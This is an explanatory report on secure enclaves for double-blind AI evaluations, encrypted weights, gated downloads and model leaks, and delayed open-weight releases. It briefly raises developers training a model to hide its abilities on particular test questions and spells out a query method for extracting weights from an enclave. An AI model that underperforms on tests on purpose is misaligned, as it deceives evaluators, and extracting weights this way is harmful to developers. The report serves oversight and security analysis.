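Evaluators who test a closed model through an API send the developer every question in plain text. If the questions later end up in training data, even by accident, the next model may score well because it has seen the test. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study they read as strong evidence that about half of 31 models were trained on leaked test questions. A developer could also cheat, for example by training a model to hide its abilities on particular questions, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns.

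An evaluator can't check whether a developer keeps a promise not to record the test questions. Sending the weights to the evaluator would solve that problem but create a worse one for the developer, because the weights could then be copied. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unprotected weights just to keep a test secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation has to protect both the developer's weights and the evaluator's test, and that current methods are particularly poor at protecting the test.

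### How an enclave runs the test

Suppose a government institute wants to ask a company's private model 1,000 secret questions about weapons. With an enclave, the test would go roughly like this.

1. **Isolated memory.** When the enclave starts, the processor creates a new encryption key and uses it to scramble everything the enclave holds in memory. The key stays inside the chip, so other software on the machine can't read the data.
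2. **Measurement.** As each layer of software loads, the machine computes a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. **Remote attestation.** The chip signs a report of these hashes with a private key, which it derives from secrets that the manufacturer built into it. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created.
4. **Checking.** The institute and the company each confirm that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hashes match the software they agreed on. If that software is open source and always compiles to an identical file, anyone can work out what the hashes should be.
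5. **Release of the secrets.** The company encrypts its weights, and the institute its questions, so that only the enclave they have just checked can decrypt them. Some systems automate this with a keyserver, which gives out decryption keys only to machines with the right report.
6. **The run.** Once both sides have approved the test program, the enclave puts the questions to the model.
7. **The output.** The enclave sends the agreed result to the agreed people, then shuts down and destroys its memory key.

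This is easiest when both sides can read all the code, but a developer's code for running its model may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code. Software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The institute therefore knows that those parts can't leak its questions, even though it can't read them.

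Cryptography alone can also prove that a particular model produced an answer, without relying on a chip maker. But according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, this slows a model down by several orders of magnitude.

### The move to graphics processors

Early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written software. Newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, which behaves much like an ordinary server. But large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and an enclave that covers only the main processor can't protect weights on the GPU. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing.

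*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) measured how much slower and more expensive it is to run a model in an enclave without a GPU. A small model ran in an enclave on Amazon's CPUs and answered 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. The enclave itself caused little of the slowdown, since the same number of CPU cores produced only 2.04 tokens a second without one.

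According to Nvidia's figures, the enclave reduces an H100's performance by less than 5%. But one H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for 40 billion parameters at two bytes each. Mistral's trillion-parameter Large 4 would need at least 25 of these chips for its weights alone. The chips would have to exchange data constantly, and the timing of that traffic could reveal something about the model even if the data were encrypted.

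### What the trials used

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in 2024. The trial used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions, according to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest proposing and approving the computation.

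The first trial in which both sides had real secrets took place in August 2026. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions from the industry group MLCommons about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. No model had ever processed these questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private questions about harmful content in a local context.

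*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the model "frontier class". Google had introduced it a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, so "real but small" would describe it better. None of the trials in the table used a leading model.

| Trial | Model | Were the secrets real? | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute, 2024 | GPT-2, a small stand-in | No, both sides used public material | One H100 on Microsoft's cloud | The process worked, but people took far longer than the machine |
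| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed; a small open stand-in | No | Amazon's ordinary processors | About 100 times slower than a GPU |
| AVERI and Google, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a real closed model | Yes | One H100 on Google's cloud | The test ran; no safety score published |
| Singapore's institute and Google, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Yes | A GPU enclave on Google's cloud | The test ran; no safety score published |

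According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers in its trial, and it gave Google a confidential report. The public therefore learned that the method can work, but not how safe the model was. Trask and colleagues relied on Nvidia's figure for the effect on speed and didn't measure it themselves.

The trial also protected AVERI's secret questions less well than the design is meant to. Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation report. Rewriting the model's software to use only open-source parts was too much work, so some of it stayed hidden and outside the approved list. Outsiders also couldn't build an exact copy of the enclave's operating system to check its hash. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it couldn't inspect all the code. The hardware still made it harder for Google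 to see the questions, but AVERI had to trust Google more than an evaluator should have to trust the company it is testing.

A neutral host would give the evaluator better protection. In 2024 the enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia did the verification. But a developer may not want its best weights in a competitor's data centre, even if they are encrypted.

Schnabl and colleagues' design would also let the public check that a company is selling the same model that was audited. Their enclave publishes a signed record linking a hash of the model to its audit result. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, each answer comes with proof that the audited model produced it. This proof is of little use if the audit was poor. They also had to compress their model to fit it in the enclave, which partly explains why it scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test,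 compared with 58.9% for the GPU version.

### Encrypted weights on a customer's machine

A hospital may want to run a closed model on its own computers so that patient records never leave the building. The developer would then have to send its weights to a machine it doesn't control. In 2022, Shevlane listed encrypting the weights as one of the protections for local copies, and noted that a developer could store the secret key on trusted hardware. He also mentioned putting the software in hardware that users can't easily access, as in a self-driving car.

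Current designs build on the idea of encrypting the weights and protecting the key. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes putting the model in an encrypted container (containers are a standard way to package cloud software). The model can't be used until the container reaches an enclave that has proved what software it is running. Red Hat says this proof, called attestation, should be mutual, so that the developer can check the machine before unlocking the weights and the customer can check it before sending any data.

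Cohere, a Canadian AI company, documents a service called Model Vault Encrypted, which runs the model in an enclave that protects a whole virtual machine. An Intel service checks the attestation. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says the cloud operator can't read the machine's memory. This protects customers' data from a cloud company that has a reputation to protect. Protecting weights from a customer who owns the machine is harder, because the owner can take the machine apart.

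Anthropic has worked on the related problem of protecting the weights on its own servers from thieves. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a small trusted program, the loader, which is the only software that can handle decrypted weights. The loader runs only code that several engineers have reviewed. The rest of the server can change often without putting the weights at risk. Anthropic was still building this early design and said it was too soon to predict what products might follow.

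A developer keeps more control over encrypted weights than over an ordinary download. It can withhold the key the next time the enclave starts. It can also build safeguards into the approved program, so that the weights won't unlock if someone removes those safeguards. Anthropic suggests that the loader could require a signature from a safety classifier before the model runs.

Secure enclaves would normally prevent the developer from seeing customers' requests. The forum post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* gives a roughly 70% chance that by mid-2027 both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services whose requests even the provider can't read. Such services would protect the weights well, but the provider's investigators couldn't search requests for patterns of abuse. Software inside the enclave could do some of this searching, though it would be hard to detect one attacker spreading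 requests over thousands of accounts on separate machines.

### What the guarantee rests on

An enclave protects its contents only if the chip maker is trustworthy. If the secrets in the chips leak, or the manufacturer certifies a fake chip, attestation proves nothing. The lowest layers of software are also closed, so outsiders have to trust the manufacturer about them. Trask and colleagues reply that these layers are the same for every user, so a cloud company can't change them to target one victim. They add that the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantee, so users can rely on it only if they think that's unlikely.

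Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makes of chip, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes it harder to fake every result but easier to steal the weights, because a flaw in any one make could leak them. If each of three makes has an independent 5% chance of a hidden flaw, the chance that all three are flawed is about 1 in 8,000, while the chance that at least one is flawed is about 14%.

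The code also has to be correct, because attestation shows which program is running but not whether it has a bug that lets data out. In Trask and colleagues' example, someone leaves remote login switched on, and an administrator changes the code after the chip has signed the report. Every layer of software is a possible way in for an attacker, so Anthropic's small loader is a sensible precaution.

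Physical security is the weakest part of an enclave's protection. Trask and colleagues say that a cloud company that inspected the memory chips would find only encrypted data. Cohere is more cautious. Its *Security Model* lists two risks the company hasn't fully eliminated, which are attacks by people with deep physical access to the hardware and side channels, or clues such as how long a computation takes. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves, including one from 2025 that exploits how a machine addresses its memory. Hardware attacks published that year made it harder to claim that an enclave is safe from whoever has the machine. Anthropic doesn't rely on encryption alone and expects the companies that run its data centres to keep intruders out.

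These attacks matter much less for evaluation than for use on a customer's premises. In the Gemini trials, the weights never left Google's data centres, so a thief would have had to get inside one, whereas a customer who hosts the machine can attack it in private for months. If 200 customers have copies and each has a 0.5% chance a year of extracting the weights, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is about 63%. A manufacturer can fix the flaw afterwards, and developers can refuse to send keys to machines without the fix, but neither step recovers weights already copied.

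### Answers that give the model away

Researchers could also use an enclave to study a model's internals. Shevlane suggested that a researcher could send the developer a tool for analysing the network, and the developer would run it and return the results. An enclave could do the same without showing the developer the tool. None of the trials tested this on a closed model. In the 2024 trial, the researcher could see the model's architecture, and the trial's report suggested NNsight, the software behind the National Deep Inference Fabric, as one possible way to hide the architecture.

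The difficulty is deciding what may leave the enclave. Suppose the model consists mostly of steps that multiply a list of 4,096 numbers, *x*, by a grid of weights, *W*, to produce another list, *y*:

*y* = *Wx*

A researcher asks to choose *x* for one step and see *y*. The developer agrees, because changing a layer's input is a standard way to find out what the layer does. She sends a list with 1 in the first place and 0 everywhere else, and the answer is exactly the first column of *W*. She then moves the 1 to the second place to get the second column. After 4,096 queries she has all of *W*, about 16.8 million weights.

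Each answer is only about 8 kilobytes and looks like an ordinary result. If the model has 30 billion parameters, she would need about 7.3 million queries to copy nearly all of it, which would take about 20 hours at 100 queries a second. The enclave would work perfectly throughout, and the code, the outputs and the person receiving them would all be approved.

Forbidding artificial inputs wouldn't stop her, because she can solve the equations for *W* if she sees what enters and leaves the step for enough different sentences. A better defence is to return less data per query. If each query returned a single number, copying the model would take about 30 billion queries, or nine and a half years at the same speed. The developer could also limit the total number of queries or return only averages over many examples. But a researcher looking for an unexpected pattern may need the detailed numbers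 that these limits hide.

Even a plain question-and-answer test has this problem, because someone who collects enough answers can use them to train a copy. Schnabl and colleagues say their system doesn't prevent this. An enclave also can't detect whether an answer is dangerous. AVERI's questions covered chemical and biological weapons, and Google couldn't see the answers. A dishonest evaluator could use such a test to get help with a weapon, so the developer still has to vet the people it admits and limit what they can ask.

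### Supervised access in a secure room

The older alternative is to bring researchers to a guarded room with a computer that the developer controls. Staff can watch them work and inspect anything they want to take away. A supervisor would probably question a researcher who sent 4,096 nearly identical queries.

A room also suits open-ended work, because a researcher who notices something odd can try another test at once. In an enclave, both sides have to approve any new code first. At the pace of the 2024 trial, 40 successive tests with new code would need about 18 hours of joint discussion. The parties could instead approve one flexible program, but its outputs would be harder to control.

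However, the room gives evaluators little protection from the developer, which can see their questions on its own machines. Visitors can also remember what they read, and the developer decides what they may investigate. The three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack worked under an agreement that ruled out investigating how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training, according to MINT Research. For testing models partway through training, Apollo Research has proposed a compromise in which evaluators would work on the developer's machines, with a limit on how fast data could leave, though this protects the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's.

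Sending people to a room also becomes expensive when many models need frequent tests. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny will need simpler approval procedures and technology that can handle many audits. Demand is likely to grow, since Illinois will require the largest developers to commission independent audits from 2028. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations to inform voluntary standards. If a standard settled the legal terms and the approved test programs in advance, evaluators could run the same secret test on each new model in an enclave and use the room only to investigate surprising results.

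## Gated downloads and the record of leaks

A researcher who works in a guarded room or through an enclave depends on the developer for every session. She may want the weights on her own machine so that she can change the model freely and repeat her experiments years later. A gated download gives her a copy if the developer approves her application, but afterwards only a contract and her conscience limit what she does with it. Toh and Jain point out that a recipient can compress the model to run on cheaper hardware, build it into an autonomous agent and give the result to others without the developer knowing.

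### A review or a click

In May 2022 Meta offered researchers OPT-175B, a language model as large as GPT-3. Meta limited the offer to academics, industrial laboratories and people in government or civil society, according to its *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. Meta (2022) reports that applicants got priority if they linked to earlier publications, wrote from an institutional email address and described their plans in detail. Staff checked each form by hand before sending a download link. By 26 July Meta had received more than 4,500 requests and given access to 668 institutions in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories.

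Other gates are nearly automatic. To download *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of open models from Switzerland, users must accept an acceptable-use policy on Hugging Face, which records their agreement. The Apache 2.0 licence lets them pass copies on, so a leak would hardly matter. This kind of gate reminds users of the rules, but for security purposes the weights are open.

A popular model can also attract more download requests than its developer can carefully review. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 150,000 requests in about a week. At five minutes each, one person working full time would need about seven years to read them.

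### What the licence left out

Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) prohibited commercial, military and surveillance uses, and made recipients liable for Meta's losses from a breach. Meta could end the licence at any time. But the agreement didn't require recipients to store the weights securely or to delete them when the licence ended. It also let recipients distribute the software for their own non-commercial research, as long as they attached the licence to each copy. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, for its next gated model, has nearly the same terms, plus export controls and a promise not to disguise one's location.

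Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military projects, which the licence explicitly prohibited. They conclude that legal terms offer little practical security once people have the weights.

### Three models that got out

At least one copy of OPT-175B was available outside Meta's system. The file list of Neko-Institute-of-Science's *OPT-175B-NumPy* shows that a Hugging Face user had uploaded a converted version by late 2023, with Meta's licence attached. It isn't clear how the uploader got the weights or whether Meta objected. The licence allowed some distribution, so this may not count as a leak.

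People also had less reason to want a copy. According to Hugging Face's *OPT 175B NumPy*, the weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the uploader needed about 600 gigabytes of hard disk as spare memory to convert them. A researcher named Sap told IEEE Spectrum that he would love to use the model but few laboratories had the equipment to run it.

LLaMA was much easier to run. Its smallest version takes up about 14 gigabytes, so hobbyists could run it at home. Meta announced LLaMA in late February 2023 as four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and approved researchers' access case by case. About a week later, on 3 March, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Copies spread through BitTorrent, which lets users share files directly with one another, so no single site could remove them all. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model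 widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available to the public.

Meta told CyberScoop that some people had tried to get round its approval process, and that it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. The statement doesn't establish whether an approved researcher posted the files or someone took them from one. The number of recipients is also unknown. Meta (2023) later reported more than 100,000 requests for access, but not how many it had granted.

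US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak on 6 June. In their letter for the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), they wrote that LLaMA had leaked "regrettably, but predictably". They asked what Meta had done to prevent this, and whether it had considered giving researchers an API or a sandbox instead. They also complained that LLaMA would write a note in which a fraudster posed as someone's son and asked for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Meta had put few safeguards in the model, so restricting downloads was most of the protection, and little remained after the leak.

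*Meta releases big, new open-source AI large language model* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2023) reports that Meta first sent take-down demands to GitHub and Hugging Face, then gave up and embraced open release. In July it made the next version, Llama 2, free for research and commercial use. Meta had tested the chat versions for safety, and it argued that thousands of outside developers would find and fix problems faster than it could alone.

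The leak may have pushed Meta towards this, but it probably wasn't the only reason. Within days of the leak, Meta had said it would not give up its open research, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023). The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success.

The third model came from the French developer Mistral, which had given it to a few chosen customers. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing* reports that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. Mistral had finished the model's main training in September 2023, on the day it released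 another model, Mistral 7B, so the leaked model had stayed private for four months at most.

The leaked copy was quantised, so it stored each weight with less precision to save space. It still matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's best open model, in most early user tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Someone soon converted it back to a standard format, which makes further training easier. Mensch commented under the files that the poster "might consider attribution", but didn't demand that Hugging Face take them down.

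### Leaks, thefts and what nobody sees

Only the Mistral case is clearly a leak by somebody with authorised access. Such leaks call for different remedies from thefts. Better vetting and heavier penalties may discourage an authorised person from sharing a file, but they won't stop a hacker who breaks into a university. A theft from a recipient is evidence against gated downloads, because the recipient wouldn't otherwise have had a copy, but a theft from the developer's own servers could happen even if the developer shared the model with nobody. The people who reportedly got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access gained only the use of the model, which Anthropic could cut off.

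The public record is also a poor guide to how often gates fail. Journalists report leaks but don't report that a model has stayed secure, which makes gates look worse than they are. But a recipient who quietly gives a copy to a friend or a government leaves no public trace, and such a leak could be more dangerous than a public one. These biases run in opposite directions, and without a count of all gated models and their recipients, it is impossible to tell which is larger.

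### How the risk grows with each recipient

Let *n* be the number of recipients and *p* the chance that any one of them leaks the file. If they act independently, the chance that all of them keep it safe is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Recipients | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
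| 668, as for OPT-175B by July 2022 | 6.5% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

A recipient with a 0.1% chance of leaking is very trustworthy, but a developer with 1,000 such recipients should still expect a leak. To keep the overall risk below 5% with 668 recipients, each recipient's chance of leaking has to be below about 1 in 13,000. Counting institutions rather than people understates the risk. If five people at each of the 668 institutions had the file, and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the overall risk would be about 96%. The risk also grows over time because copies don't expire.

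In practice, recipients' chances of leaking a model aren't independent, because everyone who has a famous model will get requests for a copy. If the chances rise and fall together, several leaks tend to happen at once, and the chance of at least one is somewhat lower than the formula gives for the same average *p*. The formula is still a good reason to keep the list of recipients short.

Developers can also try to reduce *p*. One way is to make tiny changes to the weights in each copy, so that the developer can trace a leaked file to its source. This deters leaks only if recipients know about it and expect consequences. Mistral's file had a watermark, and the customer's employee leaked it anyway. Özcan and colleagues hope that better tracing will eventually allow wider release of capable models, but accept that people can get round current methods.

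Liability for leaks gives an institution a reason to supervise its staff, but it may not deter a student from posting the file. A contract could also require recipients to keep the weights on a machine with no internet connection and to record who uses it. These measures mainly reduce theft and borrowing by colleagues. A secure enclave would go further by preventing recipients from reading the weights, but this would no longer be a download in the ordinary sense.

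If these measures together cut *p* from 0.1% to 0.01%, the risk with 668 recipients falls from 49% to 6.5%. The developer could get about the same reduction by admitting 67 recipients instead.

### What is left after a leak

Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all". Meta's restrictions still kept out most of the public, but any malicious person who went looking could find the model. He was right about determined misusers, but a gated release keeps some advantages over an open one even after a leak. An established company is unlikely to build a product on weights it has no licence to use, and take-down demands make copies harder for casual users to find. The developer also has a list of legitimate recipients to warn if it discovers a fault.

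Gating also delays wider access somewhat. The delay was about a week for LLaMA, 12 days for Stable Diffusion, and up to four months for Mistral's model. A week is useless to a defender who has software to repair. Four months might be useful, but a developer can't plan around a delay whose length it doesn't know in advance.

### The biomedical example

Özcan and colleagues proposed limiting some downloads to credentialed researchers, citing as examples dbGaP, a US database of genetic studies, and UK Biobank, which holds health data from half a million volunteers. UK Biobank has since become an example of the risks of this approach as well as a model for it.

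In April 2026 a researcher told UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. A government minister told Parliament that the breach covered all 500,000 volunteers and that three Chinese institutions had downloaded the data legitimately, according to AFP's *UK health data of 500,000 people listed for sale in China* (2026). The investigation by UK Biobank (2026) found three listings, each linked to an approved project. UK Biobank had vetted the projects and their registered researchers, but the investigation found that other people had also gained access. In one case a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login, and in another a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account.

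From 2012, UK Biobank let approved researchers download copies of its data, on condition that they deleted them at the end of the project. By mid-2024, a year before Özcan and colleagues cited it as an example, it required nearly all researchers to work on its own online platform instead. They could still export their results, and nobody checked whether those results contained the volunteers' records. The people behind the listings altered the data and exported it that way.

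Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, though it had little chance to verify this independently. UK Biobank banned the investigators and institutions involved, and closed the platform until it could check everything researchers take out. The checks will be manual at first, with an automated system due in early 2027. UK Biobank expects them to make a repeat impossible, which seems optimistic, because a reviewer could miss records disguised as results. It also plans to have researchers delete downloads from finished projects and to audit whether they did. Its contract allows such audits, whereas Meta's licences for OPT-175B and LLaMA had no terms on deletion or audits. A commentary on the case, *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026), concludes that vetting institutions and researchers "is not enough".

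A leaked dataset and a leaked model also do different kinds of harm. The main danger from the Biobank data is to the volunteers' privacy, and UK Biobank reduces it by removing names, addresses and other identifying details before researchers see the data. A developer can't remove the dangerous part of a model so easily, because the capability researchers want to study may be the same one a thief wants to use. A thief who wants to profit from health records has to find a buyer or work out whom they describe, but someone with a capable model can use it at once against people who have no connection with the study. The harm from leaked genetic data can last longer, though, because a person's genome stays the same for life and a model becomes outdated within a few years.

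UK Biobank can also punish a hospital by withholding data its researchers still need, including new measurements of the same volunteers. Someone who has downloaded a model already has everything they applied for, so the threat of a ban deters them only if they want the developer's next model.

AI developers who followed UK Biobank's current practice would keep the weights on a platform, let approved researchers run experiments there, and check what they take away. This form of structured access would replace the gated download that Özcan and colleagues had in mind.

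## Delayed open release: publishing weights after the frontier has moved on

In a delayed open release, a developer keeps a model's weights on its own platform and publishes them later. The delay can reduce the risk of misuse, even though the model remains as capable as before. By the time the weights come out, other developers may have published models just as good, so a criminal would gain little from one more. Defenders may also have fixed some of the weaknesses the model could exploit.

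### The harm that one release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to estimate a release's marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* lists its six steps. For a model that can write exploits, an analyst might apply them like this:

1. Specify the threat. A ransomware gang breaks into hospitals through software that they haven't updated.
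2. Estimate the risk without open models. The gang can already buy exploits or trick a hosted model into writing them.
3. Look at the existing defences, such as the hospitals' updates and backups.
4. Find evidence of the added risk, for instance by testing whether people with the gang's skills get further with the new model than with the tools they had.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition. It might be easy if hospitals could install updates within days.
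6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty. The gang may not have the hardware to run the model.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available in 2024 wasn't good enough to estimate how much open models add to the risk already posed by existing technology for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They thought people disagreed about the risks partly because earlier studies had covered different steps of the risk assessment and made different assumptions.

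How much risk a release adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. A new open model may add a lot to what an attacker could do with a search engine but almost nothing to what they could do with last month's open model. Each release in a series can therefore look harmless while the total risk grows. Suppose each new model makes attackers 5% more productive than the last. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after 15 releases attackers are more than twice as productive.

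Developers could also compare each model with what was openly available on a fixed date, such as a year earlier. This would show how much the total risk had grown, but it wouldn't help any one developer decide whether to publish. If 14 others are going to publish anyway, one developer's refusal hardly changes the total. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide for a single company but a poor one for a government, because a government's rules could affect all 15.

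### Measuring the lag

Researchers generally measure the open-weight lag by finding the first closed model that scored as well as a given open model and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. It found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and has put the average at four months since January 2026.

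The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for cyber skills alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave them 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and ran them through simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step break-in that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Later figures come from *Open-weight models*, a page of Epoch AI's collected research.

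| Test | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | The best at each time | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, general ability, since January 2026 | The best at each time | 4 months on average |
| AISI, cyber, models released January to September 2025 | Not named | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 months; 5 months |
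| AISI, 32-step simulated attack, July 2026 | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | Just under 7 months; over 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | Not named | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI concluded that the cyber lag had narrowed to between four and seven months. Epoch's October figure is at the top of that range, but it comes from different tests of a newer model, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, and said it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat the jump in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The US government's testers at CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model when it came out, and that it was well behind the best closed American models.

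The true lag may be longer than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because testers, to keep their questions secret, often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, which may not run them properly.

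An open model can also lag by only a few months and still be much less capable than the best closed model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, with a score of 51 on another general index, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model that June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

People without a data centre face a separate lag. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A well-funded gang could therefore run an open equivalent of a closed model months before most amateurs could run one at home.

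### How long to wait

Suppose a developer launches a hosted model, and another company will publish an equally capable open model *L* months later. If the developer publishes its own weights after *d* months, the release adds this many months in which anyone can use the capability without controls:

max(0, *L* − *d*)

If *L* is six months, publishing after two weeks adds five and a half months of exposure, publishing after four months adds two months, and publishing after six months or more adds none.

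A developer never knows the lag *L* in advance, and the average is a poor substitute when the worry is one dangerous skill. If a developer worried about cyber skills waited four months, Epoch's general average, but the lag for those skills was six or seven months, the release would add two or three months of exposure to them.

Even if a developer estimates the average lag correctly, waiting that long may not be enough. Suppose the lag for some skill is equally likely to be two months or ten. A release after six months, the average, would come four months too early half the time, so the expected exposure is two months. Past lags have varied about this much. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which used the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model after only four months,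 though without fully catching up.

The formula also treats two equally capable models as interchangeable, even when one is far cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. An attacker who can make about 45 attempts for the price of one has an advantage even if the new model is no more capable. A late release can therefore still add risk if the model is unusually cheap or easy to run.

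Waiting reduces the benefits of publication as well. Once a better open model is available, few companies will build a product on an older one. Researchers may still want the older model because it lets them study a system that many people used. Customers who built something around it can also keep running it after the developer retires the hosted version.

### What xAI, Mistral and Z.AI did

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made the clearest promises of this kind. It published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, according to People Matters, about four months after launching the chatbot that used it. In August 2025 it released what Musk called Grok 2.5, xAI's best model of the year before. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that the licence made it free for research and non-commercial use and forbade using it to train other large models. Musk said that Grok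 3 would follow in about six months.

In February 2026, when the six months were up, Musk repeated the promise by answering "Yes" to a question on X, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). By late November, xAI had apparently still not published the weights.

| Model | Launched | Weights published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | About 4 months |
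| Grok 2.5 | August 2024, as Grok 2 | August 2025 | About a year |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Apparently not by late November 2026 | 21 months so far |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | Late August 2026 | About 2 weeks |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 23 days |

Releasing Grok 2.5's weights almost certainly added very little risk, because much stronger open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba were already available. But xAI doesn't seem to have chosen the date for that reason. Musk gave a timetable without any test that the model had to pass, and TechBriefly describes a habit of publishing the previous generation once a newer one is stable. This makes commercial sense, since an old model no longer earns much. xAI also missed the date for Grok 3, which shows that outsiders can't rely much on such a promise when planning research or a product.

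Mistral's delay was much shorter and had more to do with safety. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that on 6 October the company opened a monitored API that automatically blocked malicious requests, and that it planned to publish the weights on 27 October. In the meantime, leading security companies and state authorities could test the model's cyber skills more thoroughly through a private API. The weights came out two days late, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, but still within the month Mistral had promised.

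Mistral was still training the model during the preview. It expected the published version to do better on benchmarks than the one its partners were testing, so some of their findings may not have applied to the published version. Mistral says the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The company admits that the model could make real attacks easier.

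The risk added by the release depends on what was already available. Mistral's own model card shows Chinese open models ahead on a general index, and GLM-5.3 had been out for two months. If GLM-5.3 was at least as good at hacking, *L* was already zero and Mistral had no reason to wait for rivals. But this is a guess, because all the published test results come from Mistral.

Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which wasn't long enough for rivals to catch up. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted the time to test and strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

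### Models trained to be open

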